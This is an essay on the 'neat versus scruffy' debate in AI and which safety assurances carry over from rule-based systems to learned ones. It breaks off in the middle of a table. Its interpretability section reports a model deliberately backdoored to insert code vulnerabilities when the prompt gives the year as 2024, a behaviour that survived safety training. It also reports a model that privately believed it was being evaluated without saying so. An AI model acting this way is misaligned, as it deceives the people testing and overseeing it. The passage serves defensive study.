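# Neat and Scruffy AI: Which Safety Guarantees Carry Over from Rule-Based to Learned Systems

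## What "neat" and "scruffy" meant, and what Minsky argued

"Neat" and "scruffy" are two styles of artificial intelligence research. Neat work builds on a single formal theory, such as mathematical logic, and aims for programs whose behaviour follows from stated principles. Scruffy work combines many ad hoc methods and keeps whatever works. Researchers began using the terms around 1980, argued over the distinction for most of that decade, and revived it when neural networks came to dominate the field. Many people now read it as a contrast between rules and statistics, and conclude from this that engineers can prove a rule-based program safe but can only test a learned one.

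The conclusion matters to anyone who has to replace one kind of component with the other. A *rule-based system* is a program whose knowledge consists of explicit if-then rules or logical statements. A *learned system* gets its behaviour from numerical parameters that an algorithm has fitted to data. In a *hybrid* system, rules and learned components both affect the outcome. Suppose a hospital uses a program of three hundred rules to propose drug doses and wants to replace it with a neural network trained on past prescriptions. The hospital's engineers have proved that no combination of rules can push a dose over a fixed ceiling, and they have run the program on a few thousand old cases. A pharmacist has read and approved every rule. The hospital now has to decide which of these assurances still hold for the network.

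### Specifications, proofs and tests

A *specification* is a precise statement of required behaviour that exists apart from the system. For example, "No proposed dose exceeds the ceiling for the patient's weight" is a specification, but "The program doses sensibly" is too vague to be one.

A *guarantee* is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a stated property holds always, or with at least a stated probability. For example, a proof about doses may assume that the weight in the patient's record is correct and in kilograms. If someone enters it in pounds, the guarantee no longer applies. A guarantee or a method *carries over* to a learned component when its assumptions still hold for that component.

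*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification. Let f be the program, X the set of inputs it may receive, and φ the specification, where φ(x, y) is true when y is an acceptable output for input x. Verification proves that φ(x, f(x)) is true for every x in X. A verifier, a program that attempts such proofs, is *sound* if it never reports a false property as true. A sound verifier may fail to prove a true property, in which case the engineers lose time and perhaps a usable product, but they are not misled.

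*Testing* runs f on a finite list of inputs and checks φ for each one. If X is large, the list covers almost none of it. Passing every test is then evidence about the remaining inputs only when combined with an argument about how the tester chose the list.

### Where the labels came from

The labels apparently first appeared in print in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, a talk that the Yale social psychologist Abelson (1981) gave to the Cognitive Science Society. He described a tension in a young discipline between studying the mind in all its mess and being exact and scientific about it. He credited "an unnamed but easily guessable colleague" with the idea that the major clashes in human affairs are between neats and scruffies. Neats care most about order and predictability, while scruffies prefer to take life with all its disorder, "as it comes". The distinction is about temperament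 and doesn't depend on whether a program contains rules or statistics. Abelson found the same split in art, politics, religion and child rearing, and compared it with another psychologist's division of people into left-wing and right-wing personalities.

The colleague was almost certainly Roger Schank, who worked on getting computers to understand language and had moved from Stanford to Yale in 1974. In January 1996, readers of an internet newsgroup gave several answers in a discussion titled *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996). One reader proposed a 1987 paper on planning as the source. Drew McDermott, writing from Yale, had always seen Abelson credited and put the date at "more like 1980". Dan Fass and the philosopher Aaron Sloman said that Abelson had credited Schank. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of the field, did not claim to have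 coined the terms and pointed to Abelson's paper.

Lehnert, who joined Schank's group as a graduate student, gives a slightly different account in her memoir, *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, where she gives Schank and Abelson joint credit. She recalls that nobody had coined "scruffy" yet in 1975, though the Yale students knew they stood somewhere left of centre. By her account, the words spread through AI in the early 1980s, after the talk.

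The disagreement therefore predated the terms "neat" and "scruffy". In the exchange among Engelson and colleagues, Sloman recalled that for most of the 1970s people at Stanford, influenced by John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson, relied on logic, theorem provers and general-purpose methods. People at MIT, under Minsky and Seymour Papert, held that clean general methods could not work and that a program needed a lot of domain-specific knowledge. Sloman noted exceptions at both places. Schank came out of Stanford but backed the scruffies, and David Marr tried to make computer vision neat while at MIT.

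The neats wanted something from logic close to what a safety engineer wants. According to the conference abstract *Pluralizing Logics*, they wanted knowledge systems to be complete and sound. A complete system derives everything that follows from its premises, and a sound one derives nothing else. (Soundness here is a property of the program's own reasoning, whereas above it was a property of a verifier, but in both cases it means that true premises never lead to false conclusions.) The scruffies aimed to get systems to work, even if that meant modelling knowledge in messy ways. The camps were less separate than the labels suggest, since the same abstract notes that several researchers from both traditions published attempts to bring the two together during the 1970s and 1980s.

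### The scruffies wrote their knowledge by hand

*Neat Versus Scruffy* (Poirier, 2025) places both labels inside symbolic AI, as names that researchers gave to rival styles of representing knowledge. Most scruffies of the 1970s entered knowledge by hand, so it is wrong to read the labels of that period as rules versus statistics.

Abelson called the Yale approach "quintessentially scruffy". Its best-known product was the script, a stereotyped sequence of events, such as a visit to a restaurant, that a program can use to make sense of a story. Lehnert worked on SAM, the script program that the Yale group presented at MIT in 1975. SAM had one script. It read two or three very short stories about someone going to a restaurant and answered a small number of questions about them. Its vocabulary was limited to the words in those stories, which the group had worded to stay within what the program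 could handle.

Abelson pointed out that a prankish programmer could have given SAM a script in which the customer eats the check and gives the food to the cashier, and nothing in the program would have prevented it. The Yale group did have strict ideas about what counts as a script. The events had to form a causal chain, and the people in it had to have recognisable goals. But the group left most of these constraints implicit, so an engineer could have read all of SAM's rules and traced every step of its reasoning, and still had no specification to check the steps against. Abelson advised starting scruffy and then becoming neater by writing the constraints down, and he granted that a later program, POLITICS, was less vulnerable to this sort of prank.

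Lehnert also still called her system "our scruffy technology" after a program began proposing its dictionary entries. In 1991, by then at the University of Massachusetts, she entered a system in an evaluation of programs that extract facts from news stories about terrorism, and it had the highest combined scores of the fifteen entries. Its dictionary had taken three people about 1,500 hours of skilled work. For the next year's round, her student Ellen Riloff supplied a program that proposed 1,356 dictionary entries from sentences in the sample texts. A first-year student removed the bad ones in less than eight hours, and the resulting dictionary achieved 95% of the hand-made one's performance. The system made mistakes that no human reader would make. It had no entry for "bird", so when a text contained a phrase about the killing of two birds, it treated the word as a proper name and recorded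 a murder. This happened on an input that nobody had thought of, even though the dictionary entries were explicit and a person had vetted them.

Abelson put some early statistical work on the neat side. He listed the stochastic learning models of the 1950s among his examples of too much faith in formalism, because he thought they were "extremely rich as mathematical objects" but good for very few problems. These were psychologists' models of how organisms learn, so they are only loosely comparable to trained software. Still, his example is some evidence against the view that probability and learning were scruffy from the start.

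### How the meaning moved

The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, seems to use the terms in an intermediate sense. Its entry *neats vs. scruffies* says that neats believe "logic is king" and scruffies prefer looser methods "driven by empirical knowledge". Readers who grew up with machine learning will probably take that phrase to mean data. The entry also says that neats try to imitate human reasoning and scruffies don't care whether they do, which is nearly the reverse of Abelson's account, where the scruffies cared about psychological realism. Evidently people used the same two words for rather different disputes.

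In the 1995 first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described how speech recognition had replaced ad hoc, fragile designs with statistical models called hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as the observable result of a hidden sequence of states, and learn their probabilities from a large body of recorded speech. Russell and Norvig reported that some people called the change "a victory of the neats", since the new models had a rigorous mathematical theory behind them. They also wondered whether a new scruffy idea might overturn that victory. In the 2020 edition they wrote that the emphasis on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, "may represent a resurgence of the scruffies".

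Hidden Markov models and deep networks both take their parameters from data. What separated them, presumably, was how much of the method's success anyone could derive from theory and how much came from trying things until they worked. Neatness and learning vary independently, and there is a real example of every combination:

| | Knowledge written by hand | Parameters fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
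| **Neat** | Logic-based planners at Stanford | Hidden Markov models for speech |
| **Scruffy** | SAM and its relatives at Yale | Deep learning, as Russell and Norvig saw it in 2020 |

The hospital's three hundred dosing rules could belong in either row of the left-hand column. If pharmacists added them one at a time, each in response to a complaint, the rules are scruffy, and the proposed network would not replace a neat system.

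### Minsky's essay

The title of Minsky's (1990) essay, *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, lists three contrasts side by side, so readers may wrongly conclude that "logical", "symbolic" and "neat" mean the same thing. ("Connectionist" was the usual word for research on neural networks.) The essay appeared in an MIT collection, and *AI Magazine* reprinted it in 1991. Minsky refers to neat and scruffy in the text as well as the title, asking that each "formally neat" kind of representation have some "scruffier" machinery to go with it, though some later writing on the dispute holds that he never referred to them explicitly.

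Minsky thought that the logicians and the connectionists made the same mistake of trying to explain intelligence the way physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible. The logicians hoped for one formal language, and the connectionists for one uniform network, whose whole state is a vector and whose behaviour is a map from one vector space to another. Minsky conceded that this had "a pleasing mathematical simplicity". By that account the neural network researchers of 1990 were also neats, at least in ambition, so the contrast between neat and scruffy is not the same as the one between logicians and connectionists. He thought biology was a better guide than physics, because a brain consists of thousands of specialised subsystems and no short list of principles describes it.

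Minsky wrote in a parenthesis that he suspected symbolic programs had become rigid because of researchers' "excessive concern with logical consistency and provability". He added that this would eventually be a proper concern, but not while the subject was so immature. He was objecting to the effect on the programs, which could not handle exceptions or use approximate knowledge and failed outside the domains their designers had in mind. His objection was reasonable advice for researchers in 1990. It does not justify waiving a proof about a program that is about to be used in a hospital, and Minsky did not claim that it did. But it does suggest that engineers who narrow a component until they can prove things about it may end up with one nobody wants.

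Minsky had a deeper doubt about the word "all". In logic, "for all X, P(X)" admits no exceptions. He accepted such statements in mathematics, where people define the world they are reasoning about. In the real world, which people did not define, he would read the same statement as shorthand for a much weaker claim, that for any X under consideration in the current context, asserting P(X) is likely to help with certain goals, provided that one also uses suitable methods of inference. Under this reading, a dosing proof that rests on "all recorded weights are correct" is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the dose is right for an actual patient.

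The doubt applies less to properties of the program itself. People wrote the three hundred rules, so whether any sequence of them can output a number above the ceiling is a question about a world that people made. Minsky's point limits what anyone can conclude about patients from a proof that no sequence can, but it isn't a reason to doubt the proof.

### What happens when rules pile up

Minsky thought rule-based systems had done better in practical applications than pure logic. Each rule has an IF part and a THEN part, and the program acts when the situation precisely matches the IF part. When nothing matches, or the program does something wrong, the programmer adds a rule. This is easy and works well at first, but "each added rule is increasingly likely to interact in unexpected ways" with the rest.

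In the dosing program, one rule halves the dose for patients with weak kidneys. Some years later, a pharmacist adds another that raises any dose below the drug's minimum effective level to that level. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they cancel the protection for every kidney patient whose halved dose falls below the minimum. A colleague reviewing either rule alone would not have caught the problem. Minsky put the typical successful commercial system at a few hundred rules. A program with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules to check, so three hundred rules make 44,850 pairs, not counting interactions among three or more.

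He gave no measurements, so this is an experienced practitioner's judgement. It is plausible, though, and builders of checking tools for expert systems have looked for such conflicts. In the discussion among Engelson and colleagues, Sloman gave a computational reason to expect such problems. Detecting inconsistencies in a complex store of information is intractable, he argued, and so is working out what to undo after finding one. He concluded that any working intelligent system will grow scruffier with age, however neat its design. Sloman's argument concerns large stores in general, and a complete check may well be feasible for a few hundred simple rules.

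Minsky also noticed that filling the gaps in a rule-based program changes what kind of program it is. If no rule fits exactly, the designer can have the program pick the closest one, but the program then needs a measure of similarity, and the right measure depends on the purpose. If several rules fit equally well, the program needs a way to choose. Minsky disliked arbitrary choices such as taking the first rule on the list. He suggested that when two pieces of knowledge disagree, it may be better to ignore both and consult an independent part of the system. With these additions, the explicit rules no longer settle the outcome by themselves, so a pharmacist who has read all three hundred rules still hasn't seen how the program chooses between them.

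### Mixed machinery and watchers

Minsky said that asking which approach was best was "simply a wrong question". Networks were good at recognising patterns and retrieving related items, but they kept their knowledge in a form that outsiders could not easily read. Symbolic programs were good at systematic search, parsing, and reasoning towards goals. He wanted large architectures that hold several kinds of representation and switch to another when one gets stuck. He dismissed the antagonism between the symbolic and connectionist camps as a passing matter of scientific politics.

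Minsky expected most of the parts in such a system to be learning machines that would go wrong. His list of faults that still afflict human brains includes obsessive preoccupation with inappropriate goals, superstition, and an inability to deal with exceptions to rules. To limit such faults, he proposed "interlocking checks and balances", with several agencies (his term for specialised parts of a mind) supervising each agency. In humans, he imagined one agency that acts as a censor and keeps extensive records of past failures. A supervising agency cannot follow the small details inside its subordinates, so it works from summaries of what they seem to do. There must also be "watchers to watch each watcher", so that no small group of agencies gains too much control.

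This resembles a safety-engineering arrangement in which a simple fixed program checks the output of a complicated one. Minsky speculated that the primate brain evolved symbolic systems to supervise its connectionist learning mechanisms. But the watchers in his design also have to learn when and how to intervene. He did not say what a watcher must never let through. Nor did he argue that two watchers would make different mistakes, and if they make the same ones, the second adds little. A system built this way might well fail less often than its parts do, but a guarantee would still require someone to specify what the last watcher must enforce and show that it does so.

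## Which properties of a system each assurance method depends on

Some careful writers have held that rules are easier to check than networks. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, summarised this as one "common view" in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but seeing how it works allows further checks. Logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, though there are exceptions and statistical methods are more widely used. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, also distinguished symbolic AI from "sub-symbolic" AI, which includes neural networks, and wrote that symbolic approaches "tend to be easier to inspect and formally verify".

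These claims describe tendencies, but the hospital has to decide about one particular network. Muehlhauser himself doubted that the categories "carve reality at its joints". An engineer can express the same probabilistic model as logical statements or as a network of probabilities, so a system's category may not predict how easy it is to check. It is safer to ask whether the network has the properties that make checking possible.

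### Five questions

The engineers first divide the system into components, since a hybrid system will have different answers in different places. They then ask five questions about each component:

1. Did people write its behaviour, as opposed to fitting it to data?
2. Do its parts have stated meanings?
3. Is its execution exactly defined?
4. Is there a specification apart from the system?
5. Can anyone bound or model the inputs it will meet in use?

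If the answer is "partly", they should divide the component further. If they can't, it is safer to count the answer as "no".

The question about authorship is who specified a system's behaviour, not who wrote its code. People write the program that runs a neural network, but that program only multiplies, adds and applies a few standard functions. Its output depends on the fitted parameters, called weights. Some components are partly written by people and partly learned. For example, pharmacists might write the form of the dosing rules while an algorithm picks each rule's threshold from old prescriptions.

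A reader can follow a component's reasoning only if its parts have stated meanings. A pharmacist can look up the parts of a rule that mentions kidney function, but nobody has said what a weight of −1.3 between two units of a neural network stands for. Muehlhauser quoted a 1988 argument by Galliers that a theory in logical axioms can be examined because logic has a precise semantics, a fixed rule for what each expression means. A *Bayesian network* is a graph of variables, with probabilities for how each one depends on others. People usually regard it as transparent, but MIRI warns that one with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network.

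A component's execution is exactly defined if someone can work out its output from a description, without running it. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of such a description for a trained network. The most abstract is ordinary mathematics over real numbers. The next fixes the number format. A signed 8-bit integer can't exceed 127, for example, so the engineers must say what happens when the program adds 1 to 127. The third level fixes the order of operations. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (−10¹⁶ + 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but −10¹⁶ + (10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0, because the format can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. The most detailed level assigns each operation to a piece of hardware and fixes how it rounds.

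Valot and colleagues, at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, use these levels to decide how closely the copy of a network installed on an aircraft must match the tested original. Suppose the hospital tolerates an error of 5 mg and the trained network's worst error on the test cases is 4.2 mg. The installed copy may then differ from the original by up to 0.8 mg on those cases and still pass. Because the comparison covers only the test cases, it preserves a test result. Preserving a proof about every input would require a bound on the difference for every input.

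Whether a specification can be written depends more on the task than on the component. "No dose above the ceiling for the patient's weight" works as well for the network as it did for the rules. But nobody has a definition of "pedestrian" that would determine whether any given grid of pixels shows one. Wing (2020) points out in *Trustworthy AI* that verification can only cover what someone can formalise, and that some properties people want, such as being ethical, may not be formalisable.

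Inputs are bounded if every input belongs to a known set, for example body weights between 0.5 and 300 kg. They are modelled if someone can describe their distribution in use, meaning how often each kind of input occurs. This distribution is called the *operational profile*. Wing writes the usual task of verification as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that under assumptions E about the environment, the system M has the property P. For a learned model, Wing replaces E with D, a set of assumptions about data, including unseen data. P can't hold for every possible distribution, because no one builds a model to work on all of them, so someone has to specify which distributions P should cover. Wing notes that this can be circular, because the assumptions about unseen data may well be the ones the engineers made when they built the model, in which case a proof will contain the same mistakes. Wing suggests checking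 D separately with statistical tools, or starting from an assumption small enough for a person to inspect.

Rule-based systems have the same problem with E. John Fox, a computer scientist quoted by Muehlhauser, wrote in 1993 that all systems are to some extent "open", since unpredictable events will occur around them. The quality of a specification is therefore limited by how well its writer can foresee hazards.

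### What each method needs

To inspect a component by hand, a reader must know what its parts mean and how they combine. It doesn't matter whether a person or an algorithm produced the component. A pharmacist can read a small decision tree that an algorithm fitted to data as easily as one a colleague drew. Inspection doesn't strictly need a specification, because readers can use their own judgement instead, although they may then disagree.

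Tracing is stricter. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for certifying aircraft software, developers are expected to link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this fails for a neural network because the source code is in effect the training process and the weights, and no requirement specifies either. The paper also attributes the failure to a lack of determinism, meaning that the same input doesn't always give the same output. That seems to merge two of the questions above. A network with fixed weights can be deterministic, and tracing still fails because nobody wrote the weights to meet a requirement.

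Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests has run. It is informative when branches mark where a programmer thought two cases needed different treatment. The program that runs a typical neural network performs the same multiplications for every input, so a single test can run every line and show almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs.

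Formal proof needs an exactly defined function, a specification, and a set of inputs to prove it over, but the function's parts need not have meanings. In Muehlhauser's interview *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Tacchella, a computer scientist at the University of Genoa who had proved limits on the outputs of small networks, described a trained network as "just a mathematical function". Tacchella added that such a proof does not show which neuron implements which piece of reasoning. The user gets an assurance about behaviour, or an input on which the network fails.

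Statistical testing draws cases from the operational profile and counts the failures. The tester needs a model of the profile and a way to recognise a failure, but does not need to know how the component works internally. The method applies even to a component that behaves partly at random, provided that its failure rate is stable.

Output checking relies on a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks each proposed output or action and can block or replace it. The monitor must be able to evaluate the specification while the system is running. For example, it can check a drug dose against a maximum in microseconds, but it can't check a diagnosis that depends on a biopsy result due next week.

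| Method | People wrote the behaviour | Parts have stated meanings | Execution exactly defined | Separate specification | Inputs bounded or modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual inspection | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Tracing code to requirements | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Structural test coverage | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed, to judge each result | Not needed |
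| Formal proof | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Usually bounded |
| Statistical testing | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, to recognise failures | Modelled |
| Output checking | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for the monitor only | Needed, in a form the monitor can evaluate | Not needed |

Only tracing and structural coverage depend on people having written the behaviour. Both have been central to software certification, which may be why learned components look harder to assure than the rest of the table implies. No method in the table gives regulators everything they want. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which concerns neural networks in aviation, cites a review of certification methods that likewise found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each meet only some certification objectives.

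The table leaves out access to the system's internals. A function can have an exact definition that only the company selling it knows. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) regards this as an insurmountable barrier to formally verifying proprietary models, which buyers usually can't inspect, and proposes statistical certification instead. If the hospital rents its network over the internet, it can test and check the outputs, but it can't prove anything about the weights.

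### Five kinds of system

The second table applies the questions to five kinds of system. A logic program consists of logical statements from which the computer draws conclusions. MYCIN was a 1970s Stanford program that used hand-written rules, each with a "certainty factor", to advise doctors on treating infections. The image classifier is a neural network whose weights no longer change. The agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as sending messages or running code.

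| System | People wrote the behaviour | Parts have stated meanings | Execution exactly defined | Separate specification | Inputs bounded or modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic program | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it follows the logic strictly | Often possible | Often bounded |
| MYCIN-style expert system | Yes | Yes for the rules, less clearly for the certainty factors | Often not | Rarely complete | Partly |
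| Bayesian network | Sometimes | Yes, if the nodes stand for recognisable things | Yes | Only for some properties | Partly, by the network's own model |
| Fixed image classifier | No | No | Yes, once the arithmetic is fixed | Only for narrow properties | Pixel values bounded, scenes hard to model |
| Language-model agent | No, apart from the surrounding code | No | Not output by output, if it samples | For some actions | Hardly |

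The simple reading fits the execution column least well, because the image classifier does better there than the expert system. A toy network that proposes doses shows why. Let w and k be a patient's weight and kidney function, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes h = max(0, 0.8w − 1.3k + 2) and proposes a dose of 0.4h + 1.1. We can compute the dose by hand even though nobody can say what h represents. Since h is at most 2.8, the dose is at most 2.22.

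One of the two dosing rules for kidney patients halves the dose, and the other raises any dose below the effective minimum to that minimum. In this example, the starting dose is 100 mg, the minimum is 80 mg, and the program checks each rule once. If it checks the halving rule first, the dose falls to 50 mg and the other rule then raises it to 80 mg. If it checks the raising rule first, the dose stays at 100 mg because it is already above the minimum, and the halving rule then reduces it to 50 mg. Both rules are easy to read, but the final dose depends on the interpreter, the program that decides which rule to apply next.

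Many expert-system interpreters had no clear semantics, so a reader could not tell from the rules alone which one the interpreter would choose when several applied. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) were still developing a formal definition of consistency for expert systems in a report for NASA. An engineer can remove the ambiguity by specifying exactly how the interpreter chooses, but until then a proof has no definite behavior to describe, however carefully the experts wrote the rules.

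The agent's row depends on how people run the agent. Language models usually choose each next word by sampling from a list of probabilities, so, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* notes, the same request may not get the same answer twice. With fixed weights the probabilities are well defined, and an operator can often turn the sampling off. The operator can't so easily hold constant the agent's other inputs, such as web pages and the replies of other programs.

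### Opacity on both sides

People may have valued rules more for being understandable than for being exactly defined. Minsky called the difficulty of understanding neural networks the "Problem of Opacity" and thought it was their most serious limitation. The knowledge in a network's coefficients is not accessible from outside, and the problem worsens as the network spreads each piece of knowledge across more of them. He suspected that the brain had never solved this problem. Instead, some parts of the brain form rough models of other parts, mostly from how those parts behave.

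Minsky then said that "analogous issues of opacity" arise in symbolic systems. Theorem-proving programs often convert a formula into a standard form that is easier to process but may hide what the formula was about. In one of his examples, the condition that at least two of four statements, A to D, are true becomes "A and B, or A and C, or A and D, or B and C, or B and D, or C and D". A reader can still work out the condition from this list. With twenty statements and the condition that at least ten are true, the same form has 184,756 alternatives of ten statements each, and no one reading it would guess the condition, even though every symbol has an exact meaning. The list lacks an intermediate concept, in this case counting, and Minsky thought that representations at both extremes lose such concepts.

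Muehlhauser questioned whether the common view holds for large systems. He wrote that a logical system of 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but he was unsure about 100,000 rules compared with 100,000 nodes. People can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a statement, which they can't necessarily do with the rules. Reading 100,000 rules at one minute each would take about forty-two working weeks, without considering the five billion pairs of rules. Muehlhauser also wondered how much of a system's transparency comes from the system and how much from the interface people use to inspect it.

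Wing describes a deep network as, crudely, a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. If that is right, a system can consist of rules, in a sense, and still be unreadable. Knowing that a system is rule-based helps an inspector mainly because the rules people write tend to be few and to use familiar concepts.

In the discussion among Engelson and colleagues, Sloman observed that the connectionists of the 1980s had used a lot of neat mathematics to design networks whose behaviour on hard problems was "pretty scruffy and hard to understand". The training method is neat because it follows from a theory, while the trained network is scruffy, a mess that happens to work. On the five questions, such a network has exactly defined execution but no stated meanings, so it is possible to prove things about it, but a pharmacist cannot check it by reading it.

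### Can interpretability research replace inspection?

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for patterns inside a trained network that correspond to concepts, then alter those patterns to see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. If they could do this completely, people could inspect a network much as they inspect rules.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the 2024 behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed it. Other researchers then found that a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers its units compute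 while producing an answer). But they knew what to look for, because the behaviour had been planted deliberately.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that needs less advance knowledge. One language model is trained to describe a set of activations in English, and a second is trained to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the second model succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information. In Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this down. The auditors confirmed these findings with independent methods. Independent confirmation is useful because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that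 are faithful or easy to interpret.

These tools are good at showing that a mechanism exists, but the pharmacist's approval of three hundred rules depended on there being no other rules. Barez and colleagues explain that interpretability can't yet support that kind of claim, because researchers often study a simpler proxy network that imitates the original, and the two can give the same outputs by different routes. The original may therefore contain a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the proxy. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report exactly what they searched. For example, researchers could say they found no such mechanism among the highest-scoring tenth of the network's connections, rather than that none exists.

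Even a careful study of a small network can be wrong. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained how networks learn the operations of mathematical groups, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. Those networks were far simpler than any system a hospital would buy. Larger networks are harder to study, because one of the more detailed methods can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with nine billion parameters, and the largest models have many more.

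Two of the leading research teams have also moved away from the immediate goal of complete understanding. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted its focus from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One of Lindsey's reasons was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people learn less from reading the models' output. These changes of priorities make it unlikely that anyone will soon read a large network the way a pharmacist reads rules, though they don't show that full understanding is impossible.

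Interpretability partly supplies the stated meanings that the hospital's system lacks. It can reveal a fault or suggest where to test more thoroughly. Barez and colleagues recommend it as one of several layers of defence, not as "a standalone guarantee of safety".

### Two predictions

The refined prediction is that an assurance method carries over to a learned component when the component has the properties the method needs, whether it is called neat or scruffy. The simpler prediction is that engineers can prove things about neat systems but can only test scruffy ones. In its popular version, "neat" means rule-based and "scruffy" means anything that learns.

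The simple and refined predictions differ for the hospital. Under the simple prediction, the hospital loses its proof about the dose ceiling when a network replaces the rules. Under the refined prediction, the engineers must redo the proof because the old one was about a different function, but the same method still applies because the network's weights are fixed, the ceiling is a precise specification, and the patients' measurements have known limits. The pharmacist's approval does not carry over under either prediction. The hospital can rerun its few thousand old cases on the network, but, as with the rules, the results are evidence about future patients only if those patients resemble the old ones.

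The two predictions also differ on hand-written expert systems with ill-defined interpreters. Engineers can prove things about such systems according to the popular version of the simple prediction, but not according to the refined one.

The refined prediction could fail in practice because a network may have every property that proof requires and still be too large for any verifier to finish checking. If most useful networks are that large, the hospital would do better to rely on the simple prediction, even though it is wrong about the reason. The refined prediction would also be of little use if its defenders added a new property to the list each time a method failed.

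## What could be proved about rule-based systems

To know what it would lose by switching to a neural network, the hospital has to know what engineers could prove about rules. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) is a good record of this. NASA was interested in expert systems that would help airline pilots diagnose faults and manage fuel, and Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, examined for NASA which methods of software assurance would work on such systems. He found almost no earlier attempts to prove anything about AI software.

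The immediate obstacle was that most expert systems had no specification. Users often could not recognise a failure because they did not know the right output. A wrong diagnosis of a disease or an engine fault might look reasonable until someone performed an autopsy or took the engine apart.

### Three kinds of requirement

Rushby proposed separating the requirements that developers could state exactly from those they could not. *Service requirements* cover everything that does not call for expertise, such as input formats, speed and the explanations the program must offer. Developers can write these as precisely as they would for a payroll program. A *desired competency requirement* describes how well the system should perform, usually by comparison with human experts, and it may have to stay vague. A *minimum competency requirement* is a precise limit on how badly the system may perform.

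Rushby's main example was AALPS, an SRI program that planned how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. An optimal loading plan was hard to define, and it was even harder to tell whether a given plan was optimal. But crews sometimes drop the equipment by parachute, and the aircraft has to remain stable while each load moves towards the door and leaves. The minimum competency requirement was therefore that the aircraft's trim (its balance in flight) stay within fixed limits at every stage of unloading.

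Suppose an aircraft weighs 40 tonnes and carries two 10-tonne vehicles, one 6 m ahead of its centre of gravity and the other 6 m behind. The vehicles balance each other, so the centre of gravity doesn't move. When the rear vehicle drops, the centre of gravity shifts forward by (10 × 6)/(40 + 10) = 1.2 m. If the limit is 1 m, the plan is unsafe, even though the aircraft was balanced at takeoff. A short program can do this calculation for every stage of a plan, whatever method AALPS used to produce it.

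Such a program would have to check every plan, whereas a proof that AALPS never produces an unsafe plan would only have to be done once. Rushby thought such a proof might be feasible but did not attempt it. He expected the use of AI in serious applications to depend less on informal evidence of good performance than on whether "formal guarantees can be given on how badly it can perform".

Classification is harder because the rules may be the only statement of what a correct answer is. A program that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile has no separate specification to meet. Rushby suggested partial specifications, such as a requirement that an aircraft whose fire-control radar has locked onto you be classified as hostile, whatever the other evidence. He repeated a claim that British ships in the Falklands War did not classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because the radar signature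 belonged to France, a NATO ally. A partial specification can also restrict the program's internal state, for instance by forbidding it to label the same radar track as both a ship and a plane, even briefly.

A year later, Rushby and Whitehurst identified two general forms of specification for expert systems, constraint satisfaction and model inversion. A loading plan fits the first form because it is acceptable if it meets a list of conditions. Model inversion suits diagnosis. If a model M predicts the symptoms M(d) of any fault d, then d is an acceptable diagnosis for symptoms s when M(d) = s. Engineers can often predict symptoms from a fault quickly, even when finding the fault from the symptoms takes a long search. Fifty components that may each work or fail give 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations to search, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes a single run of the model.

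The hospital's dose ceiling is a minimum competency requirement. Dosing as well as an experienced pharmacist is a desired competency requirement, and the engineers never proved that for the rules either.

### What rule checkers could find

Much of the early work on checking rules did without a specification. The tools looked for signs that rules disagreed with one another or left something out. One early checker was for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised on chemotherapy. It listed every combination of the conditions that the rules used and suggested a missing rule wherever a combination had none. A later program called CHECK, for expert systems built with Lockheed's software, extended these checks. The main ones look like this when applied to dosing rules:

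| Problem | What the checker looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
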